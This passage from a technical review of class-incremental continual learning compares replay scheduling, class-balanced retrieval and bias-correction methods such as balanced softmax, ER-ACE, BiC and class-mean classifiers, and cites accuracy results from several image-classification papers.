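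The absolute accuracies are very low. On Tiny-ImageNet with reservoir storage, the passes raised accuracy from 7.8% to 9.4%, a relative gain of about a fifth. The network started from random weights, saw each new image once and replayed only eight images per update. Dai and colleagues present these as results for that restricted setting, not as a reproduction of ER-ACE's published scores.

Only the replayed part of each batch was balanced. In the last group of the balanced CIFAR-100 stream, each new class had about 3.3 images per update and each old class 0.08, a ratio of about 41 to 1. The experiment therefore shows how to make better use of a few replayed images, but it is weaker evidence about batches in which all classes have equal shares.

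Dai and colleagues tested the network with a running average of its recent weights, which usually raises accuracy. When they repeated the reservoir experiments without this averaging, the passes still beat independent draws by 1.0 to 2.6 points. Independent balanced draws clearly beat uniform retrieval on only one of the four streams. In this setting, bringing classes back regularly mattered more than equalising their average shares.

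### When the passes make little difference

Scheduling which classes to replay matters only when a batch can't hold every class. Dai and colleagues replayed 32 images per batch on CIFAR-10, enough to include all 10 classes each time, and, as expected, found no material gain from scheduling.

They also tested a vision transformer pretrained on a large collection of photographs. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when randomised passes replaced independent balanced draws. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other depictions of 200 ImageNet classes. An asterisk marks a 95% confidence interval that includes zero.

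| Stream | Images replayed per update | Memory | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 32 | 500 | −1.09 | +0.22* |
| Balanced | 16 | 500 | +0.30* | +0.48* |
| Balanced | 8 | 500 | +0.66* | +0.85* |
| 10 to 1 | 32 | 500 | −0.14* | +0.17* |
| 10 to 1 | 8 | 500 | +2.08 | +1.53 |
| 10 to 1 | 8 | 5,120 | +3.51 | +2.36 |

The passes helped only on long-tailed streams with eight replayed images, and even there, fixed cycling did about as well in three of the four tests. With 32 replayed images, the passes never clearly helped, and they lowered accuracy by about a point on the balanced CIFAR-100 stream.

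The passes don't always help when independent draws leave long gaps. With eight replayed images and a memory of 500, the gaps were slightly longer on the balanced streams than on the long-tailed ones. On ImageNet-R, for example, the 99th-percentile gap was 64 updates on the balanced stream and 61 on the long-tailed one, but only the long-tailed stream showed a clear gain from the passes.

The gain also depends on memory size. With a ResNet trained from scratch on the 10-to-1 CIFAR-100 stream, the passes added 1.2 points with 5,120 slots but only 0.3 with 200. The smaller memory lost all its examples of a class about 16 times per run, and a better schedule can't help a class that is no longer in memory.

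### Is gap length the cause?

The argument that gap length matters is based on how ER-ACE trains. Its loss mask stops new images from lowering the logit of an old class that is absent from the incoming batch, but replayed images of other classes still lower it. If the output layer has a learned bias for each class, plain gradient descent therefore lowers a class's bias at every update where neither the new nor the replayed images include that class. Training on CIFAR-100 with independent draws, Dai and colleagues measured an average drop in bias of 0.0019 over gaps of 1 to 4 updates and 0.0093 over gaps of 33 or more.

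Without the mask, the passes' gain over independent draws fell from 1.23 points to 0.30 on the 10-to-1 CIFAR-100 stream and from 1.16 to 0.09 on the Tiny-ImageNet one, and neither remaining gain was clearly above zero. This is probably because, without the mask, new images lower the logits of absent classes at every update, which no replay schedule can prevent.

The benefit of class-balanced retrieval also depended on the mask. In separate tests, independent balanced draws beat uniform retrieval by 2.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.0 on Tiny-ImageNet with the mask, but had no advantage without it. These results may therefore not carry over to replay with an ordinary loss. In DER++, a replay method that also trains the network to reproduce stored logits, the passes gained only 0.10 and 0.24 points over independent draws without the mask, compared with 1.02 and 0.87 with it.

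The falling bias cannot directly explain the main accuracy results, because the output layer in those experiments had no biases. Long gaps could still do harm in other ways, so Dai and colleagues also tested reusing each shuffled order several times before reshuffling. The gains are in percentage points over independent draws, on 10-to-1 streams.

| Times each order is used | CIFAR-100: class pairs that shared a batch | Gain | Tiny-ImageNet: class pairs that shared a batch | Gain |
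|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (randomised passes) | 73.9% | 1.23 | 56.8% | 1.16 |
| 4 | 60.1% | 1.15 | 42.5% | 1.20 |
| 16 | 51.5% | 1.04 | 36.4% | 1.23 |
| Always (fixed cycling) | 16.8% | 0.47 | 7.4% | 0.84 |

Short gaps alone do not explain the results. Fixed cycling has a shorter maximum gap than the other schedules, but it gained least on both datasets, and its gain on CIFAR-100 could be due to chance. More varied pairings do not fully explain the results either, since on Tiny-ImageNet the learner did at least as well when it used each order 16 times. Reusing an order changes both the gaps and the pairings, so the test can't separate their effects. Dai and colleagues therefore credit the gain to the schedule as a whole. To isolate the effect of gap length, an experiment would have to lengthen the gaps while keeping the pairings equally varied.

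### Typical and similar examples

The class-balanced rules above choose a random example of each class they draw, but a learner can also favour particular examples or classes. Hickok and Kudithipudi compared several ways of doing this on a large pre-trained object detector, which they trained further on 15 datasets in sequence. Half of each batch came from the new data and half from memory. The memory held about 50,000 images from the detector's original training and none from the new datasets, so the experiment measured how well replay preserved old abilities, not how well it handled a growing set of classes.

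The detector's scores are mean average precision, a standard measure that runs from 0 to 100. On one of its original datasets, the detector scored 24.2 before the further training. After that training, it scored 0.0 without replay, 21.8 with uniform retrieval, and 22.2 with fixed cycling.

Two more selective rules reached 22.5. One follows *GRASP* (2023), which replays the most typical examples of each class first and gradually moves on to less typical ones. The other draws classes more often if they resemble the new images. Combining the two gave only 22.1, perhaps because the combined rule did not leave enough randomness in the selection. Scores were much higher with any form of replay than with none, but the choice of rule changed them by less than a point.

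Hickok and Kudithipudi also tested limits on repeating images. With the similarity rule, limiting each stored image to one appearance during training on each new dataset raised the score from 21.8 to 22.1. This resembles a randomised pass, but over images instead of classes. Another version, which allowed no repeats until a third of the memory had been replayed, lowered the score to 21.6.

### Choosing examples by expected harm

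Another approach is to replay the examples that the next update would damage most. Aljundi, Caccia and colleagues (2019), in *Online Continual Learning with Maximally Interfered Retrieval*, proposed the best-known version. With the settings they used on CIFAR-10, each update works like this:

1. The learner works out how ten new images alone would change the weights, from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, but does not keep the change.
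2. It draws 50 candidates at random from the memory.
3. It calculates how much the trial change would raise the loss $\ell$ on each candidate.
4. It replays the ten candidates with the largest increases alongside the new images and makes the real update.

The score of a stored example $x$ is

$$s(x) = \ell(x;\theta') - \ell(x;\theta) \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{new}}^\top \nabla \ell(x)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $L_{\text{new}}$ is the loss on the new images. The approximation, which holds for small steps, shows that the rule favours examples whose gradients point against the gradient of the new images. If jackals are arriving, it will tend to pick fox photos, because training on jackals lowers the fox logit on them.

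In the original tests on CIFAR-10, with room for 100 images per class, this raised final accuracy from 41.3% with random replay to 47.6%. With 20 images per class, the gain was 2.3 points. On Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy rose only from 24.7% to 25.2%, although forgetting fell by 5.5 points.

Later comparisons found more mixed results. *Online Continual Learning in Image Classification* (2021), a survey with its own experiments, tested the rule on three class-incremental streams. The third, CORe50, contains pictures of 50 everyday objects. Each cell gives the final accuracy with random replay, then with maximally interfered retrieval.

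| Memory | CIFAR-100 | Mini-ImageNet | CORe50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.6%, 7.6% | 6.4%, 6.4% | 23.5%, 27.0% |
| 5,000 | 17.0%, 18.2% | 14.5%, 16.5% | 27.5%, 32.9% |
| 10,000 | 18.4%, 19.3% | 15.9%, 21.0% | 28.2%, 34.5% |

The rule never did worse in these tests, and on CORe50 it helped at every memory size. But random replay did slightly better in the survey's tests that replaced the output layer with a classifier that compares images with class averages. With 5,000 slots on CIFAR-100, random replay reached 27.6%, against 27.0% for maximally interfered retrieval. Much of the rule's earlier lead may therefore have come from partly offsetting the output layer's recency bias.

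Xu, Wasilewski and Krawczyk (2024), in *Balanced Gradient Sample Retrieval for Enhanced Knowledge Retention in Proxy-based Continual Learning*, also tried the opposite rule, using a learner that compares images with a trainable template for each class. On CIFAR-100, the learner reached 49.08% when it replayed the most harmed candidates, 49.09% when it replayed the least harmed ones, and 47.63% with random replay. An even mix of the most and least harmed reached 49.96%. If the benefit came specifically from protecting the most harmed examples, replaying the least harmed ones should not have worked equally well. Xu and colleagues argue that a mix helps because it covers a wider variety of examples.

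Selecting images by harm can also undo the balance between classes. When Dai and colleagues combined maximally interfered retrieval with ER-ACE and replayed 32 images per batch, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was about half the roughly 33% achieved with uniform retrieval. The replayed images came from an average of 7.4 classes per batch, against 21.7 with uniform retrieval. Independent balanced draws beat uniform retrieval by 1.9 points, and randomised passes beat it by 2.4. The narrow range of classes probably contributed to the poor result, but the test does not prove this, because maximally interfered retrieval also changes which images of each class the learner sees.

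The trial update and the scoring also take extra computation. Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, gave every method the same amount of computation on each of three large streams, two of which ended with 2,000 classes. Methods whose selection rules needed extra passes through the network could make only half as many updates and did significantly worse than uniform retrieval. Prabhu and colleagues did not run maximally interfered retrieval, which they considered unsuitable for their setup, but it has the same kind of overhead.

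Class-balanced retrieval did about as well as uniform retrieval in those tests, and 2.5 points better in one. Each batch contained 1,500 images, so on the two streams that ended with 2,000 classes, most classes would return within an update or two, and a better schedule could improve little. Randomised passes would at least not have used any of the training compute budget, because shuffling a list of classes doesn't require running the network.

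## Can the bias be corrected without balancing the batch?

A learner can correct much of its bias towards new classes without balancing the batch by changing the loss, adjusting the logits after training, or dropping the output layer and comparing images with class averages. Most of these corrections still need a few stored examples of each old class. Several also correct the same bias that balancing does, so combining them with balancing gains less than their separate results suggest.

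### Adding log frequencies to the logits

If nine in ten training images show new classes, a network learns that an unclear image probably shows a new class. This is true of its training data but wrong for a test with equal numbers of each class. Balanced softmax puts the imbalance into the loss, so that the logits don't have to express it. Jodelet, Liu and Murata (2022), in *Balanced softmax cross-entropy for incremental learning with and without memory*, multiply each class's term in the softmax by $n_k$, the number of images of class $k$ in the current training set:

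$$q_k = \frac{n_k\,e^{z_k}}{\sum_j n_j\,e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_k + \log n_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + \log n_j}}$$

The learner minimises $-\log q_y$ during training. At test time it leaves out the counts and applies the ordinary softmax to the logits.

Suppose the wildlife camera has nine photos of deer, a new class, for every stored photo of a fox. The first three rows of the table give the total push on the fox logit from nine deer photos and one fox photo when the two logits start out equal. The last row is for an unclear photo whose features are twice as common among foxes as among deer, and it assumes that training has converged.

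| | Ordinary softmax | Balanced softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Push from nine deer photos | −4.5 | −0.9 |
| Push from one fox photo | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| Total push | −4.0 | 0 |
| Probability of "fox" for the unclear photo at test time | 0.18 | 0.67 |

Balanced softmax builds the ratio of nine deer photos to every fox photo into the loss. When the two logits are equal, each deer photo therefore lowers the fox logit by only 0.1, and the updates from the two classes cancel out. With ordinary softmax, they cancel out only once the deer logit is higher by $\log 9$, or about 2.2, and this gap remains at test time.

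Jodelet and colleagues tested the loss on a simple replay learner that also used distillation. On ImageNet, with 100 new classes per step and 20,000 stored images, average accuracy over the ten steps rose from 46.7% to 64.2%. On CIFAR-100, the learner started with 50 classes, added the rest ten at a time and kept 20 images per class. Its average accuracy rose from 43.8% to 62.2%. The accuracies are now old, but only the loss differed within each pair. The loss also adds almost no computation.

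The raw counts may not be the best weights. In one variant, the learner multiplied the counts of all old classes by a factor that it adjusted on a small balanced set during training. This raised the CIFAR-100 result from 62.2% to 64.1%, but it lowered the average from 52.1% to 49.6% when the classes arrived two at a time.

Balanced softmax fails when no old images are stored. Every old class then has a count of zero, which removes it from the softmax, so the network isn't trained to distinguish old classes from new ones. Jodelet and colleagues showed this with LUCIR, an older method that also penalises changes in the features. They trained it on 50 ImageNet classes, then on 50 more in five steps, without storing any images. With balanced softmax, final accuracy was 79.4% on the first 50 classes and 4.6% on the later ones. With ordinary softmax, accuracy on the first 50 fell to 29.8%.

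A compromise gives each old class a small pretend count, here 1/500 of a new class's. This raised LUCIR's average accuracy over the steps to 66.3%, compared with 58.6% for a count of zero and 60.7% for ordinary softmax.

### ER-ACE: ignoring absent classes

ER-ACE, the replay method behind most of the retrieval experiments above, also removes old classes from the softmax, but only for new images. If $C_{\text{new}}$ is the set of classes in the incoming batch and $C_{\text{all}}$ is the set of all classes so far, the losses on a new image and on a replayed one are

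$$L_{\text{new}} = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{c\in C_{\text{new}}} e^{z_c}}, \qquad L_{\text{replay}} = -\log \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{c\in C_{\text{all}}} e^{z_c}}$$

The network therefore learns to tell deer from foxes later, once deer photos have entered the memory and come back as replayed images.

Caccia, Aljundi and colleagues designed the method in *New Insights on Reducing Abrupt Representation Change in Online Continual Learning* (2022) to protect the features as well as the logits. By the time a new class arrives, the old classes form tidy clusters in feature space, and the untrained features of the new class often land among them. With ordinary replay, the old clusters, rather than the new features, moved sharply within a few updates. A large memory could repair this damage over time, but repair was difficult with a small one. The paper reports an average relative gain in accuracy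 of 36% over existing methods, including ordinary replay.

They also found that the model learned the current classes poorly when they restricted the softmax for replayed images too, so that old and new classes never competed.

If the incoming batch contains only one class, as it always does when examples arrive one at a time, the sum in $L_{\text{new}}$ has one term, so the probability is 1 and the loss is zero whatever the logits are. A camera that receives a single lynx photo, or a batch of only lynx photos, would learn nothing from them until they came back from memory.

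### Adjusting the logits after training

A learner can also train with the skewed loss and repair the output layer afterwards. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Large Scale Incremental Learning*, did this with two numbers. Their method, BiC (short for "bias correction"), keeps the logits of the old classes and changes those of the newest group to

$$z_k' = \alpha z_k + \beta$$

In the example with nine deer per fox, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = -\log 9$ would remove the bias exactly. BiC instead freezes the network and fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ by gradient descent on a small, balanced set of held-out images. The images have to be held out because the network already fits the stored images it trained on, so the logits of those images would hide much of the bias.

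The table shows the final accuracy on CIFAR-100, with 20 classes per step and 2,000 stored images.

| Version | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Replay | 39.8% |
| Replay and distillation | 40.3% |
| Replay, distillation and BiC | 56.7% |
| Replay and distillation, then an output layer retrained on all images of all classes | 60.9% |

The last row shows the highest accuracy a new output layer could reach on those features, using data the learner would not normally have. Two fitted numbers recovered about four-fifths of the gain from that new layer. This is strong evidence that much of the lost accuracy came from a simple offset between new and old classes.

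The held-out images can't also be used to train the features. Wu and colleagues set aside a tenth of the stored images, which is two or three per old class when there are 80 old classes. Setting aside four-tenths lowered final accuracy to 51.2%. BiC's advantage over balanced fine-tuning was greatest with many classes. After 1,000 ImageNet classes, the correct class was among BiC's top five predictions 73% of the time, compared with about 52% for balanced fine-tuning. The two methods were close on CIFAR-100, where balanced fine-tuning was slightly ahead when the classes arrived five or ten at a time.

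He, Wang and Chen, in *A Tale of Two CILs*, avoid the held-out set by calculating the correction. Suppose images of each class look the same in training and testing, and only the class frequencies differ. Bayes' theorem then says that the learner should change each logit to

$$z_c' = z_c + \log\frac{p_{\text{test}}(c)}{p_{\text{train}}(c)}$$

This correction is called post-scaling. For the half-new, half-old batches with 98 old classes described earlier, it would lower the logits of the new classes by 3.9 relative to those of the old classes. Balanced softmax makes the same correction during training. The formula also covers test sets with unequal class frequencies, if the learner knows those frequencies.

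Correcting the bias by shifting the logits relies on two strong assumptions, that the network has converged and that the few stored photos of a class represent it well. If all the stored fox photos were taken at night, for example, shifting the logits can't make up for the lack of daytime photos.

He and colleagues compared post-scaling with other remedies on CIFAR-100 and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with shrunken images. Weight aligning, another correction applied after training, rescales the output layer's weight vectors so that those of old and new classes have similar lengths. For methods with a separate correction step, the table gives the final accuracy before and after that step.

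| Remedy | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Post-scaling | 38.9% → 44.4% | 37.1% → 48.4% |
| Weight aligning | 39.6% → 48.0% | 31.9% → 47.2% |
| BiC | 35.2% → 41.4% | 28.2% → 36.8% |
| Balanced fine-tuning | 38.3% → 43.3% | 35.9% → 46.1% |
| Reweighting the loss | 37.2% | 38.1% |
| Repeating old images until the classes are equal | 35.1% | 35.9% |
| Discarding new images until the classes are equal | 35.1% | 37.3% |
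| Training on all data together | 66.9% | 72.7% |

Both ways of equalising the training set did worse than a correction after training. Repeating the old images, which is close to class-balanced sampling from a small memory, scored slightly below the uncorrected network in the post-scaling row. He and colleagues suggest that resampling and reweighting may damage the features. With 70 passes over the data, the network may also have memorised the repeated images. The result is less relevant to single-pass learners, which repeat their stored images less. But it suggests that, with long training, learning the features from all the data and correcting the logits afterwards can work better than balancing throughout.

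### Normalisation layers

Corrections to the logits can't reach a bias that arises earlier in the network. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which put each feature on a standard scale. During training, such a layer takes the mean $\hat\mu$ and variance $\hat\sigma^2$ of a feature $h$ over the mini-batch and computes

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{h-\hat\mu}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

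where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trained weights and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with BiC's.) At test time, the layer uses running averages of the means and variances from training.

If most images in the batch come from new classes, the batch mean and variance mostly describe those classes. Suppose a feature averages 0 on old images and 4 on new ones, with a variance of 1 within each set, and the batch holds three new images per old one. The batch mean is then 3 and the variance 4, so an old image with a value of 0 is normalised to −1.5. If the next group of classes averages −4, the mean moves to about −3 and the same old image is normalised to above +1. The later layers then receive a very different input for that image, even though the weights before the normalisation have not changed.

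Cha, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Balanced Batch Normalization for Exemplar-based Class-Incremental Learning*, measured the effect of the bias by correcting a trained network's batch normalization layers with the full data of all classes. Recomputing only the means and variances slightly lowered accuracy, because $\gamma$ and $\beta$ had adapted to the skewed values. Retraining $\gamma$ and $\beta$ as well raised accuracy considerably, although they make up less than 1% of the network's weights.

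This remedy needs no old data beyond what is stored in memory. Suppose a batch holds 36 new images and 12 stored ones, six from each of two earlier groups. The normalization layer splits the new images into six sets of six and adds all 12 stored images to each set. Every set then contains six images from each of the three groups, and the layer averages the means and variances of the six sets. A related rearrangement reduces the skew in how $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are trained.

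The table gives final accuracy with ordinary and then with balanced normalisation, for ten groups of ten classes and 2,000 stored images.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet subset |
|---|---|---|
| Replay alone | 36.4% → 39.9% | 39.7% → 45.7% |
| Replay with balanced fine-tuning | 39.8% → 44.0% | 40.9% → 45.5% |
| Replay with separate softmaxes for old and new classes | 42.7% → 44.8% | 49.3% → 51.5% |
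| BiC | 44.6% → 45.3% | 52.5% → 52.0% |

Balanced normalisation raised the accuracy of balanced fine-tuning by four to five points, so a final round of balanced training had not fully corrected the bias. It did not reliably help BiC, and with 20 groups of five classes it lowered BiC's accuracy by two to three points. Cha and colleagues think this is because BiC is specialised in correcting heavily biased predictions.

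A class-balanced mini-batch prevents the normalisation problem because its mean and variance represent all classes equally. But when there are many more classes than examples in a batch, each batch contains a different selection of classes, so the mean and variance fluctuate.

### Comparing images with class averages

The recency bias of an output layer comes from its trained weights, so another option is to classify without them. A nearest-class-mean classifier, which iCaRL uses, averages the features of the available images of each class and picks the class with the closest average:

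$$\hat y = \arg\min_c \lVert \phi(x) - \mu_c\rVert, \qquad \mu_c = \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\phi(x_i)$$

The number of images affects how accurate an average is, but it does not make a class more likely to win.

In *Supervised Contrastive Replay*, Mai, Li and colleagues left the training of five older methods unchanged and replaced only their final classifiers with one that uses class averages computed from the images in memory. With ordinary replay and 1,000 stored images, accuracy rose from 11.2% to 16.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 37.7% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose for every method, dataset and memory size they tested. Gradient-based selection gained less than most because its memory held few or no images of some classes. Class averages therefore still depend on a storage rule that keeps images of every class.

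As long as the features keep changing, the learner needs stored images to recompute the averages. If it freezes the features, it can update each average as examples arrive and then discard them:

$$\mu_y \leftarrow \mu_y + \frac{\phi(x)-\mu_y}{n_y}$$

where $n_y$ includes the new example. The final averages do not depend on the order of the stream, and there is no mini-batch to balance.

Streaming linear discriminant analysis, the method that Hayes and Kanan combined with frozen features, adds one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share, according to *Explainable Lifelong Stream Learning Based on "Glocal" Pairwise Fusion* (2023). The matrix records how features vary within classes. If the method treats the classes as equally common, the logit of class $c$ is

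$$z_c = \mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1}\phi(x) - \tfrac12\,\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

Suppose one feature reflects brightness, with a standard deviation of 4 within each species, and another reflects ear shape, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Foxes average (0, 0) and lynxes (2, 2). A photo at (3, 0.2) is closer to the lynx average in straight-line distance. But its brightness is typical of either animal, while its ear shape is 3.6 standard deviations from the lynx average. The method accounts for this through the covariance matrix and classifies the photo as a fox.

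Jodelet and colleagues tested both classifiers on frozen features trained on the first half of the classes. The other half arrived in ten steps. The table gives average accuracy over the steps. PODNet is an older replay method that also penalises changes inside the network.

| Method | Stored images per class | CIFAR-100 | 100 ImageNet classes | All of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest class mean | 0 | 59.5% | 65.7% | 59.6% |
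| Streaming discriminant analysis | 0 | 60.1% | 66.8% | 61.5% |
| Replay with distillation | 20 | 37.0% | 42.2% | 36.7% |
| The same with balanced softmax | 20 | 58.3% | 68.3% | 62.1% |
| PODNet with balanced softmax | 20 | 66.6% | 74.9% | 68.7% |

Streaming discriminant analysis roughly matched replay with balanced softmax without storing any images. A stronger replay method beat streaming discriminant analysis by six to eight points, presumably in part because the replay method's features could adapt to the later classes.

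Freezing the network is more attractive when it is large and pretrained. *An Efficient Replay for Class-Incremental Learning with Pre-trained Models* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes SimpleCIL, a baseline that uses each class's average feature vector from the frozen network as that class's weights in the output layer. SimpleCIL outperforms many methods that adapt pretrained networks by training prompts, which are small additions to the input.

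If the frozen features already separate the classes, balanced batches are unnecessary, but the learner can no longer improve the features. If those features barely distinguish foxes from jackals, the two class averages lie close together, and more photos will not move them apart. A single average also describes a varied class poorly. Foxes photographed by day and by night may form two clusters, with an average between them that resembles neither. Streaming discriminant analysis must also store its matrix, which takes about a megabyte with 512 features, as much space as roughly 340 uncompressed CIFAR images.

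### Separate classifiers for new and stored images

ER-ACE protects old classes by preventing new images from being compared with them, which also slows the learning of new classes. Wen, Heinis and Choi (2025), in *Inclusive Training Separation and Implicit Knowledge Interaction for Balanced Online Class-Incremental Learning*, instead use two output layers that cover all the classes and share features. The stream classifier trains on the new images and, in some settings, also on the stored ones. The buffer classifier trains only on stored images, so new images can't directly lower its logits for old classes.

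After each update, the buffer classifier's weights move 1% of the way towards the stream classifier's. An extra loss term also pulls the features of each stored image towards the stream classifier's weight vector for its class and pushes them away from those of other classes. At test time, the method, called BOIL, compares images with the class averages of the memory, so the two classifiers serve only to train better features.

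Wen and colleagues tested BOIL in a single pass with ten new and ten stored images per update. The table shows final accuracy on CIFAR-100, averaged over ten runs. It includes GDumb, which trains only on its balanced memory.

| Stored images | Ordinary replay | ER-ACE | GDumb | BOIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16.5% | 23.0% | 10.8% | 26.3% |
| 2,000 | 19.7% | 25.6% | 16.7% | 30.3% |
| 5,000 | 20.4% | 27.7% | 29.2% | 33.1% |

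BOIL's lead is smaller on Mini-ImageNet with 5,000 stored images, where it scored 28.5%. LODE, a 2023 method that splits the loss on new images into two parts, scored 28.4% when it also used class averages.

A separate test on CIFAR-10 added only the two classifiers to replay with class averages. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 58.2% to 58.8%, but it became more even across classes. Accuracy on the worst class rose from 24.2% to 35.2%, while accuracy on the best class fell from 83.1% to 80.7%. Some recency bias remained. The test set had 2,000 images of the two newest classes, but the network assigned 2,932 images to those classes with one classifier and 2,404 with two.

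### Replay without stored images

Privacy rules or a lack of space may prevent a learner from storing any images. It can instead store a summary of each class, called a prototype, such as the mean and spread of the class's features. It then draws artificial features from the prototype and replays them through the output layer. Prototypes go out of date as the network changes, and they describe a class more narrowly than real images do.

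Xu and Krawczyk (2026), in *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, changed both the artificial features and their weights in the loss. They move some features part of the way towards the nearest feature of another class, which gives the network practice near the boundary between the two. The weights depend on a pretend number of examples, $N_c$, that grows with the age of the class. For a class that arrived with group $t_c$, its value during group $t$ is

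$$N_c(t) = \min\left\{N_{\max},\; N_{\min} + (N_{\max}-N_{\min})\left(\frac{t-t_c}{T}\right)^{\gamma}\right\}$$

where $T$ is the total number of groups and $\gamma$ sets how fast the number grows. The weight of the class in the loss is

$$w_c(t) = \frac{1-b}{1-b^{N_c(t)}}$$

which is close to $1/N_c(t)$ when the constant $b$ is close to 1. Xu and Krawczyk let $N_c$ run from 100 to 500, so an old class can end up with about a fifth of the weight of a new one.

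Xu and Krawczyk's adaptive class-balanced loss does not equalise the classes. Each batch has 64 real features of new classes and 64 artificial ones of old classes, so a new class already has more examples than an old one, and the loss widens the gap. They justify this by arguing that prototypes carry less information than real images, so giving prototypes a large fixed weight would make the network fit the new data poorly.

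The table gives final accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet, averaged over five runs.

| Version | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prototype replay | 34.5% | 28.4% |
| With boundary features | 35.1% | 30.4% |
| With age-dependent weights | 35.4% | 30.9% |
| With both | 35.8% | 31.8% |

The complete method also scored higher than the best competing method on Tiny-ImageNet with 40 groups, 23.2% to 21.5%. On CIFAR-100 with 20 groups, it scored 34.9%, slightly below the 35.5% of a method that corrects the prototypes for changes in the features.

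Bringing the batch closer to balance did not help. In the 20-group test, Xu and Krawczyk raised the number of ordinary artificial features per batch from 64 to 256, which cut the ratio of examples per new class to examples per old class in the last group from 19 to about 5. Accuracy fell from 28.4% to 27.2%, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. The extra features were drawn from the same narrow summary of each old class, so they gave the class more weight but added almost no information about it.

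### Replacing balanced batches or adding to them

Balanced softmax and fully balanced batches correct the same bias, so a learner needs only one of them. The counts in the balanced softmax must match the data the network trains on, which may differ from the stream. If every class has the same share of the batch, the counts should be equal, and the formula reduces to the ordinary softmax. A learner that drew deer and foxes equally often but still used the stream's counts of nine deer to one fox would overcorrect and favour foxes by nine to one in unclear photos.

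Balanced softmax can also replace the round of balanced fine-tuning at the end of each step. In Jodelet and colleagues' ten-step ImageNet test, LUCIR finished at 40.4% without balanced fine-tuning, 48.3% with it, and 51.4% with balanced softmax instead. Balanced softmax also made LUCIR's predictions less biased before the end of a step.

ER-ACE is more a complement to balancing than a substitute for it, because it changes the loss on new images but not the share of replayed images that comes from each class. In experiments by Dai and colleagues, drawing classes equally from memory added about two points when combined with ER-ACE's loss, but made no improvement without that loss.

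Using class averages helps less when another correction is already in place. On Mini-ImageNet with 1,000 stored images, Wen and colleagues found that class averages raised the accuracy of ordinary replay from 14.2% to 18.9%, but that of ER-ACE only from 20.5% to 21.9%. Class averages slightly lowered the accuracy of PCR, a method that already trains the network to match each image to a vector for its class.

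Wen and colleagues' GDumb results suggest that the choice also depends on memory size. GDumb, which trains only on the balanced memory, was far worse than ER-ACE with 1,000 stored images but 1.5 points better with 5,000. ER-ACE learns from the whole stream. However, GDumb can make many passes over its memory, so the comparison does not separate the effect of balance from that of longer training.

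## What forgetting remains when the batches are balanced?

A network that trains on class-balanced mini-batches can still forget some old classes much more than others, and its accuracy can drop sharply for a while after new data arrives. It can also fit the few stored examples of an old class without learning to recognise the rest of that class. Storing more examples helps with all these problems, but the temporary drop occurs even if the learner keeps all its past data.

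### Equal storage, unequal forgetting

Xu, Meng and colleagues (2024) were the first to report, in *Defying Imbalanced Forgetting in Class Incremental Learning*, that storing equal numbers of examples per class does not produce equal forgetting. They trained networks on 50 CIFAR-100 classes and then on the other 50 in groups of ten, five or two, storing 20 images of each class. The first 50 classes had similar accuracies right after training on them, but by the end some had lost far more accuracy than others. This happened with ordinary replay and with LUCIR, BiC and iCaRL, three methods designed to reduce forgetting.

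The classes that lost the most accuracy tended to resemble the new ones. To measure resemblance, the researchers took the network trained on the first 50 classes and recorded the average logit it gave each of those classes on images of the later classes. This average correlated at about 0.6 with the share of accuracy the class later lost.

They used the finding to design a remedy called CLAD. For each new class, it finds the 10% of old classes with the highest average logits on the new images. An extra loss term then pushes the features of the new images away from those of the stored images from these old classes. With ten new classes per step, this raised LUCIR's average accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 66.2% to 67.6%. Pushing the new images away from randomly chosen old classes, or from the least similar ones, lowered accuracy, which supports the idea that similarity matters. But Tamajo and colleagues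 object that a higher average doesn't show that CLAD made the forgetting more even.

The batches in these experiments were also far from balanced. The networks trained on the new and stored images pooled together, so each new class had 25 times as many images as each old one.

### Forgetting with equal shares

Tamajo and colleagues came much closer to testing balanced batches. They divided CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet into groups containing 10%, 20% or 50% of the classes. The memory kept a random 40, 100 or 200 of each class's 500 training images (8%, 20% or 40%). From the second group onwards, each update used 64 new images and 64 stored ones. When the second group arrives, there are as many old classes as new ones, so every class has the same expected share of the batch, but by the third group each new class has twice the expected share of an old one.

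They sampled 1,200 of these training steps, varying the order of the classes and the random seed, and measured the forgetting of each old class $c$ as

$$F_c = \frac{A_c^{\text{first}} - A_c^{\text{now}}}{A_c^{\text{first}}}$$

where $A_c^{\text{first}}$ is the accuracy on the class at the end of the step that introduced it. A class that falls from 80% to 60% has a forgetting score of 0.25, and a class that improves has a negative one.

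The table gives the results for the second group on CIFAR-100, where the batches were balanced. The middle column is the difference in forgetting between the most and least forgotten classes. The last column compares the average forgetting of the more forgotten half of the old classes with that of the less forgotten half.

| Stored images per class | Most forgotten minus least forgotten | Worse half minus better half |
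|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 0.46 | 0.19 |

On Tiny-ImageNet, the two differences averaged 0.70 and 0.28 for the second group. In 12% of all sampled steps, the network forgot its worst class heavily while its best class ended slightly above its first score. The network reached that higher score with only the stored images of the class, although it had originally trained on all 500.

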